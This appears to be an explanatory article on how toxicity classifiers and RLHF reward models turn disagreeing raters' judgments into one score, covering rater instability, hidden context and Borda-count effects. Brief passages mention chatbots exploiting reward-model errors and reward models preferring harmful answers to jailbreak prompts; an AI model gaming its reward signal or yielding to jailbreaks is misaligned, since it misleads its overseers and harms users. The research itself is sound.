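# Predicting how a typical person reacts to text: disagreement, missing context and the choice of raters

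## What does it mean to learn a typical person's reaction to text?

A learned reaction score is a machine-learning model's numerical estimate of how a person would respond to a piece of text. The response might be offence at an online comment, or a preference for one chatbot reply over another. To build such a model, a company or research group pays raters (also called annotators or labellers) to judge many thousands of texts, then trains the model to predict how they would judge new ones. Most systems give each text, or each prompt and reply, a single score and use it for all readers.

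The most familiar scores come from toxicity classifiers, which help websites find abusive comments, and reward models, which guide the training of chatbots. The scores are calculated differently, but both kinds of model learn from a small number of people's ratings and are used to predict how people in general would react.

### Toxicity: the Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free web service. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw came away thinking of abuse mainly as something that drives people out of conversations.

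Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This defines toxicity by a comment's predicted effect on other people rather than by its words or its author's intent, so the same sentence could be toxic in one forum and harmless in another.

Evidence on whether rudeness drives people away is mixed. Jigsaw cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had held back from posting something after seeing someone else harassed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds when researchers removed toxic posts. These findings can both be true, since the target of an insult may go silent while onlookers stay. If so, a comment has no single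 effect on "someone" for a score to predict.

The raters answered a slightly different question. Their instructions, quoted by Rieder and Skop, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while either is enough under the instructions. A rater could therefore mark a comment toxic because it was rude, without considering whether it would make anyone leave.

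Each rater read a comment without the conversation around it and picked one of four options. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists these as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Rieder and Skop report at least ten raters per comment, while a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the site modsys gives three to ten. According to that documentation, a comment that 6 of 10 raters tag as toxic gets a label of 0.6.

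The share of raters who react to a comment doesn't show how strongly they reacted. A comment that mildly annoys six of ten raters gets 0.6, while one that badly frightens three and leaves seven unmoved gets 0.3. Jigsaw built a separate score, Severe Toxicity, to pick out the "very toxic" cases. Researchers who reuse the data sometimes discard more information. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which uses Jigsaw's public collection of news-site comments, converts the shares into majority verdicts, so a 6-to-4 split and a unanimous vote get the same label.

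Next comes the training. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a later version of the model, which Jigsaw trained on 38 million labelled records to output a single value between 0 and 1. Training minimises a quantity known as cross-entropy. For a comment with label 0.6 and a predicted value p, the cross-entropy is

−[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

and it is smallest when p = 0.6. Over many similar comments, then, the model's best strategy is to output the average share of raters who objected. It is forecasting a vote.

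The score that a website receives differs somewhat from that share, however, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Toxic comments are much rarer in real comment sections. They made up 8% of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity when half of all comments are toxic, then by Bayes' rule it means only about a 44% chance when 8% are. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking comments than for estimating how likely any one of them is to offend. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw group behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation, saying that the models make too many errors, and suggested uses such as helping human moderators choose what to review.

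Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### Preference: the reward model

Toxicity raters judge one text at a time, which works badly for chatbot replies. Most people can say which of two poems about a goldfish they like better, but few could score one on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots to give replies that people prefer, relies on such comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that raters often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

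Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One reply is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second reply. The comparison label records only that choice, not whether the rater cared about accuracy, length or the note of caution.

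A reward model turns a large pile of these choices into a score r for each reply. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives one half. As the gap grows, the probability climbs towards 1. To find the gap that matches a given win rate, rearrange the formula into odds:

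P / (1 − P) = exp(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. If they choose A 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20.

In practice, the developer takes a language model and replaces its final output layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network to make the average of ln P(chosen over rejected) as large as possible. The correction is strong for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round and almost zero for one that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

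Only differences between the learned scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also fit the data equally well. A reward of 3.2 is therefore neither good nor bad on its own.

Because the model scores every reply on a single scale, it also predicts the results for pairs that nobody compared. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the gaps between the scores add up to ln 16, so the formula predicts that raters prefer A to C 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. If they actually chose A over C only 60% of the time, no assignment of scores could match all three results.

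Once trained, the reward model replaces the raters. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chatbot can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model instead of writing better replies. Even if the raters disagreed, the chatbot is trained on a single score for each reply.

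### An earlier scale of pleasantness

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a well-known dataset of over 130,000 examples for testing whether language models could predict ordinary moral judgments. It used the phrase "typical person", which appears in neither Perspective's definition nor the Bradley-Terry formula. For the utilitarianism task, workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. They had to rank from the perspective of "a typical person from the US", whatever their own tastes.

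A second group of workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded the sets with substantial disagreement. The task used about 23,000 pairs. The researchers trained models on them with the logistic formula that reward models use, which placed every scenario on one scale of pleasantness. The best model ordered 82% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, and 67% of a harder set from which the researchers had filtered out easy cues.

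Another of the models gave some strange individual scores. It gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 1.9 predicts that people would call the half-full cup more pleasant 87% of the time, although the cup is the same. People might do so, because the wording suggests a mood. Wording doesn't explain why winning $100,000 scored 15.2 and winning $101,101 scored only 11.5. These models were small by the standards of 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a current system would do. The dataset's design is less dated. Hendrycks and colleagues were open about keeping to clear-cut cases and assuming that each scenario contained everything relevant. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

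### Why designers want one number

Cost is a large part of the reason to train a model instead of asking people to rate each new text. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and says much of the first batches goes to waste. But the developer pays for the ratings once, and the model can then score new text for almost nothing. Perspective was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

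Training algorithms also need a single number. To make a chatbot's replies "better", an algorithm needs a way to determine which of any two replies to favour. If honesty, warmth and brevity were scored separately, somebody would have to decide how much extra warmth makes up for a loss of honesty. A single score already includes that trade-off, though usually nobody chose it deliberately.

Having one number per text also makes comparison easier. A moderator can sort a thousand comments and start at the top, and a developer can say that this month's model beats last month's. Borkan and colleagues, writing about measures of bias in toxicity models, grant that a single metric is simplest to work with, but they propose five because one would hide too much.

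In 2026 such scores are used mainly in training and testing chatbots. Liu and colleagues describe the standard form of RLHF as two stages, training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning. They also describe newer methods that learn from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert reports that Arena, which ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two replies, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. Comment moderation is also changing tools. Discourse, whose forum software could warn users or flag posts when Perspective's score passed a threshold, now recommends that forums move off Perspective.

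### Five assumptions

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who thought that everything in life could be weighed on a common scale. The most basic premises RLHF has inherited, according to the paper, are that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. Even if both are true, a single score can describe how people react to a text only if five more specific assumptions also hold, at least roughly.

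1. Each rater has a stable reaction to a text, which the rating reports. A moderator who shrugs at a sarcastic comment at nine in the morning may flag the same comment at noon, after three hours of reading abuse.
2. Where raters differ, the differences are only noise around a shared answer. A joke about a religion may amuse most people outside it and hurt most people inside it, and more ratings will not bring the two groups together.
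3. The text on the screen is enough to judge by. "I know where you live" is reassuring from a friend who has offered you a lift, and frightening from a stranger in the middle of an argument.
4. The raters represent the target population, meaning the people whose reactions the score describes. Paid raters in one country may take offence at an insult that football fans in another use as a greeting.
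5. The reaction carries moral authority, so that what people like or dislike tells us what ought to be said. A patient may much prefer to hear that a lump is nothing to worry about, when the doctor ought to recommend a biopsy.

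## Does one person have one stable reaction?

A single rating is a good guide to someone's reaction only if that person would give roughly the same rating again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that chatbot developers have rarely checked this, although survey researchers and psychologists have studied the problem for sixty years. That older research offers three reasons why an answer can look like a settled preference without being one.

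### Answers that look like preferences

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, after comparing the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and many issues, the correlation was close to zero. These people had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paid raters have another reason to answer, because the task requires a rating even when they have no opinion.

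A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever is salient at the time. The psychologist Paul Slovic described the idea in a 1995 article. In experiments, people choose option A over option B but then score B higher. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate". The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations and sample a few of them when asked a question. Someone judging a cautious medical reply on Monday might remember a needless health scare, and judging it again on Thursday might remember a friend's late diagnosis, and both judgments would draw on things the person cares about.

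People can also understand the question differently. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for practical steps. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the difference. Perspective's either-or instructions left its raters similar room for interpretation.

### Similar texts, different scores

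Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, raters scored chatbot replies on a hundred-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

To find near-repeats, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM (1 means identical) and above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

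Both figures are imperfect measures of people changing their minds. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases had identical replies as well as identical prompts, and a person can like one answer to a question more than another without being inconsistent. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. A robustness check with the same similarity cutoff and 43,933 pairs gave a rate of 54.9%.

The PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected the scores to differ in four of them. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps on pupils. A rater could sensibly find the second more intrusive. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were differences in the direction the researchers expected.

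The other three pairs are a better test because each contains much the same request in different words. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

The average scores for the reactor requests also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Random wavering would tend to cancel out across 91 people, so the wording probably pushed many of them the same way. One would expect this if preferences are constructed, but also if raters thought the requests meant different things. Most people don't know what boron does in a reactor, and the lower-scoring request refers to maximising power output, which sounds like an engineer's ordinary job.

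In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent cases, a person rated the same reply to the same prompt from the same chatbot more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement errors, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the question, and judged one to be a real but unsettled opinion.

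These counts can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their own judgment, calling a case a non-attitude partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category. The scores for "Hi there!" could also differ because PRISM raters were comparing rival replies, and the same greeting might deserve 100 next to a broken reply and 10 next to a charming one.

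Inconsistent raters were more lenient, which is the paper's most worrying result for developers. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated harm 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters lean one way, collecting more ratings won't average the problem out. Developers also couldn't easily screen these raters out in advance, because age, politics and other traits barely predicted who they were.

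But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random groups of that rater's scores

This measure doesn't use retests. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If random groups of each rater's scores also had a variance of 800, the ratios would be about 0.02 and 1. The second rater looks far less consistent, but may be separating mild prompts from severe ones, and might give the same scores tomorrow. That rater's average is also lower, at 60 rather than 94. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from how the researchers defined consistency.

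The 18.6% figure has the same weakness, and it also comes from small panels. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, the labels of 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent raters took part. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Asking the same person again

The more direct test is to show people the same item again days later. Researchers seldom do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

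*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest from October 2026. Participants compared two chatbot replies to their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 cases (68%). Where they had first called a reply "much better", they favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

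With numbers this small, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so those who didn't favour the same reply again hadn't always switched to the other one. The result still led the researchers to test their models only on the strong preferences.

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. When judging whether a text was offensive, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. A rater's earlier label was therefore only slightly better than another person's at predicting their later one. The researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so people would presumably label ordinary comments more consistently.

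The larger retests are in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), where people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The task is quite different from judging a comment or a chatbot reply, but preference data has the same format, a single choice between two options. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order.

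People stuck to their usual answer at least 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial comparisons. Misclicks can't explain much of this inconsistency, because a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight listed features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly split.

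These percentages look better than the 74% for offensive texts, but they measure something different. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The chance that any two of their answers match is

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

so hard kidney choices are about as unstable as disputed judgments of offence. For a clear case at 99%, the same calculation gives 98%.

Some of the change was gradual. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. Some participants had come to rely on fewer features of the patients. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or got bored. A developer would want to keep the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which it was.

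### Would raters notice a reversed choice?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

One rater chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When then shown the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

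Wu concludes that raters construct preferences during the task. The experiment is weaker evidence for that than the 91% suggests, because nobody asked the raters to choose again. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they picked and still pick the same one the next day. Some raters also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. The result gives more reason to doubt the practice of asking raters to explain their choices than to doubt the choices themselves.

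### Weak preferences, inattention or no opinion?

The Bradley-Terry model allows a person's choices to vary. It is a random-utility model, meaning that each option has a fixed value for a person, plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next. If someone chooses reply A with probability p each time, two of their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to p = 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and that is still a clear preference. The model also fits the kidney studies, where people changed their answers mostly on close calls.

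A more worrying explanation fits the 68% equally well. Suppose people have firm opinions on 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the other 64%. Half of the random choices would match by chance, so self-agreement would again be 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. In that case, most of the labels would come from non-attitudes.

Asking a third time wouldn't help show which account is right, because under both, people would give three matching answers on 52% of the comparisons. Asking ten times would help, because people would give the same answer every time on about 11% of comparisons if everyone has an 80% preference, but on 36% if the answers are a mixture of firm opinions and coin tosses.

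Constructed preferences are harder to separate from weak ones. If people sample from a fixed stock of considerations, as Zaller proposed, their choices will look just like those of a random-utility model. The two accounts differ when something irrelevant, such as the wording, changes which considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues base their reply to the noise modellers on this difference. They grant that a more elaborate noise model could account for the variation, but argue that it would make it harder to distinguish an answer with no information in it from one that is informative only for a particular wording.

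How much this matters for a reward model depends on which labels are wrong. Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, and a reward model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal. That is harsher than real indecision, since a rater tossing a coin would reverse only about half of the close pairs. Coin tosses between nearly equal replies also do little harm, because they teach the model that the replies are nearly equal.

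Inattention must explain some of the inconsistency, most likely including the 47 for a reply that just repeated the question, but it doesn't explain all of it. Everyone in the 404-person kidney study had passed the attention checks, and slower responses went with less stable answers, whereas careless rushing would produce the opposite pattern. Attention checks can be very easy, though: one used by Boerstler and colleagues involved a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by ten years.

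*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who re-read the material agreed with each other more often, while those who went back and forth between two replies agreed less. Going back and forth looks more like indecision than laziness, but the experiment measured agreement between raters, not whether each rater would make the same choice again.

A study that could separate the explanations would repeat each comparison several times, reword some of the questions, and give raters a way to say they have no preference. It would also include pairs of identical replies to catch people who aren't reading. The explanations make different predictions:

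| Explanation | Same question again | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | Favours one side, but not every time | Equivalent wording makes no difference |
| Non-attitude | Close to a coin toss | Rater often takes a "no preference" option |
| Constructed preference | Varies with what comes to mind | Equivalent wording shifts many people the same way |
| Different understanding | Can be perfectly stable | Raters explain the question differently |
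| Inattention | Erratic, even on easy items | Rater misses identical replies |

Parts of this design are already in use. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people judge how similar two replies were, used both identical pairs and delayed repeats in reversed order. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that basic retesting, with 5% of the items repeated, would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 rating project. These repeats would be enough to find the most erratic raters, but not to tell whether they had no opinion or had formed a new one each time.

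## When people disagree, what does the single score stand for?

Even if every rater had a settled reaction and reported it accurately, a single score would still have to combine the reactions of different people. Suppose ten people rate how offensive a joke is from 0 to 100, and five give it 5 while the other five give it 95. The mean is 50, a moderate level of offence that none of the ten felt.

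### Four meanings of "typical"

The usual alternatives to the mean don't help with this joke. When the ratings are put in order, the two in the middle are 5 and 95, and by convention the median is their average, which is again 50. The most common answer is a tie between 5 and 95, and a majority vote on whether the joke is offensive also ends in a tie.

With less symmetrical ratings, the four summaries give different answers. Suppose the ratings of a second joke are 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 30, 60, 90, 100 and 100:

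| Meaning of "typical" | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | The total offence, divided equally among the ten |
| Median | 25 | The point with five people on either side |
| Most common answer | 0 | The largest group who gave the same rating |
| Majority verdict | Not offensive | Six of the ten ratings are below 50 |

Each of these is a reasonable answer to how a typical person would react. Which one a model learns depends on how its error is measured in training. A model that minimises squared error learns the mean, and one that minimises absolute error learns the median. For the first joke, training on squared error pushes the model towards a guess of 50, even though that guess is off by 45 for everybody, because its average squared error is only 45² = 2,025. A guess of 5 is exactly right for half the people but off by 90 for the rest, which gives an average of 4,050.

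Perspective predicts the share of raters who will object to a text. This share is also a mean, with each objection counted as 1 and every other response as 0. The share is still easy to interpret when people disagree, but a mean offence score of 50 could come from a divided group or from one where everyone is mildly irritated.

In 1835, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet described an imaginary "average man" whose traits were the averages of people's traits. He treated people's differences from this average man much as astronomers treated errors in repeated measurements of the same star.

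### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model's score is harder to interpret because it comes from choices between replies, not from ratings. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a score represents when the choices depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the model's input. If the model sees only the prompt and the reply, hidden context includes the rater's identity, mood and instructions, as well as the day of the week.

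Their experiment used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which question a rater was answering. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The combined model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness data. Its score blended answers to two questions, although no rater had said how to weigh them.

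The paper's main theorem is that, with unlimited data, a reward model blends preferences by ranking replies by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a reply beats another reply. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the theorem and traces the equation behind it to a 1929 article on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

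Training raises or lowers the score r(y) of a reply y until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, for every reply y,

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y chosen over z)

where z is a randomly drawn rival. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is its actual average win rate, the Borda count. (Both averages count a reply's match with itself as a tie.) Since the left side rises whenever r(y) rises, a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

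So the model gets each reply's overall record right, but it can get individual match-ups wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for feedback on a poem, and there are three possible replies: a blunt one, a gentle one, and a clumsily worded version of the gentle one. Three of five raters like bluntness and rank the replies blunt, gentle, clumsy. The other two rank them gentle, clumsy, blunt. The win rates are:

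| Reply | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt reply beats both other replies head-to-head, yet the gentle reply has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives scores of about 1.55 for gentle, 1.24 for blunt and 0 for clumsy. Those scores predict that raters will choose blunt over gentle 42% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time. The Borda count can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head comparison, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness.

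If the developer cleans the data by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, a different reply wins, and the chatbot learns to give that one instead. The model learns only that blunt beat gentle, blunt beat clumsy and gentle beat clumsy, so blunt comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take majority votes this way, and that doing so replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

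The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose the two raters who like gentleness actually prefer the blunt reply to the clumsy one. If they answer honestly, the blunt reply's average rises to 80% and it wins. They can make the gentle reply win instead by pretending to prefer the clumsy reply to the blunt one. Paid raters probably have little reason to do this, but a campaign group that supplied feedback to a public chatbot might.

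### When the Borda theorem holds

In its original form, the theorem assumes that the pairs for comparison are drawn uniformly at random. Drawing them differently can change the ranking even if no rater changes their mind. In the poem example, if the clumsy reply comes up less than half as often as each of the other two, the blunt reply overtakes the gentle one, because the gentle reply gets fewer easy wins against the clumsy one.

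*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tiny change in how often one reply is sampled changes which reply ranks first. Two equally large groups disagree about which of two replies is better, and both find a third reply tolerable. One of the disputed replies ranks first when the third makes up 2% of the replies sampled, and the other ranks first when it makes up 4%. The disputed replies are almost tied against each other, so how each compares with the third reply decides the ranking. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

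Chatbots are likely to produce an uneven sample of replies because they tend to write many versions of the same answer, with the sentences reordered or a few words changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of other replies, even though the number of near-duplicates in a dataset depends more on the chatbot that wrote them than on what people like.

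The theorem also assumes that the model can give each reply any score, independently of the rest. Real reward models calculate scores from features that replies share, so changing one reply's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about reward models that multiply a fixed list of features by learned weights. It proves that such a model can score one reply above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons are wrong for that pair. The theorem doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

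### Do reward models favour bland replies?

A reply can have a good average record by being many people's second choice. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries. One third of people love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
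| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean value but the highest Borda count. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time. If people always choose the summary they value more, it wins two thirds of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this helps explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", since the training formula favours consensus even without deliberate safety training.

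Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party valued each of the four answers. The third answer on the scale, one step from "not at all likely", had the highest Borda count, although it was every group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean value. The researchers calculated the values by applying a formula to each group's answers, and they chose this question as an illustration, so the result doesn't show how often rankings by Borda count and mean value differ.

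If one chatbot has to answer a question about abortion for everybody, a bland reply that most people can accept may be better than one that 55% love and 45% hate. But a user who wants a short summary gains nothing from a medium-length one chosen as a compromise with people who wanted a long one.

### What happens to strong feelings?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another interpretation of the Borda count, as the average percentile at which people rank a reply among all the replies under consideration. Someone who finds a reply slightly irritating and someone who finds it devastating may both rank it last, and their reactions then count the same.

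The researchers illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. But the information could be very valuable to a student who can't otherwise afford college.

To see what a reward model would learn, let reply A leave out the grant and reply B mention it. Suppose 80% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. The mean values are:

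A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92

On average, B is better. But if everyone always picks the reply they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher. The choices would be the same if the majority cared enormously and the minority hardly at all.

Real people are less predictable, which helps B here. Suppose each person chooses by their own Bradley-Terry rule, in which a number β, which can be called sharpness, multiplies the gap in value between the two replies. The higher the sharpness, the more reliably people choose the reply they value more. With a sharpness of 10, each member of the majority picks A 73% of the time, because they value it only 0.1 more than B, and the minority almost never pick it. A still wins, with 0.8 × 73.1% ≈ 58.5% of the choices. With a sharpness of 5, the majority pick A only 62% of the time and the minority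 pick it 0.7% of the time, so A's share falls to 49.9% and B narrowly wins.

| How people choose | A's share of the choices | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more valued reply | 80% | A |
| Sharpness 10 | 58.5% | A |
| Sharpness 5 | 49.9% | B |
| Sharpness 1 | 47.4% | B |

People waver more when they care less, so the noise in their answers carries information about how strongly they feel. Some of the inconsistency seen in retests is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know the mean. Removing it, for instance by asking each person five times and keeping only their usual answer, would move the data back towards the top row of the table.

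The information is hard to extract, though. With a sharpness of 5, the developer would need about two million comparisons of this one pair to distinguish A's share from 50% with 95% confidence. The noise also has to depend on how much people care, and misclicks and fatigue make people inconsistent regardless.

Noise in people's choices doesn't let us recover the mean exactly, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. If a gap in value of 0.1 already moves a person's chance of choosing A from 50% to 73%, a gap of 1 can't move it ten times as far. The problem would disappear if the curve were a straight line. Suppose the chance of choosing A were 1/2 plus half the gap in value. The majority would choose A 55% of the time and the minority never would, so A's share would be 44%, which is exactly 1/2 plus half the average gap of −0.12.

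The obvious alternative is to ask for ratings. If people reported their values, a model trained to minimise squared error would learn 0.80 and 0.92; Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general case. But this assumes that people use the rating scale the same way. One student may give a 90 where another who feels the same gives a 70, and someone who wants more influence can give only zeros and hundreds. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

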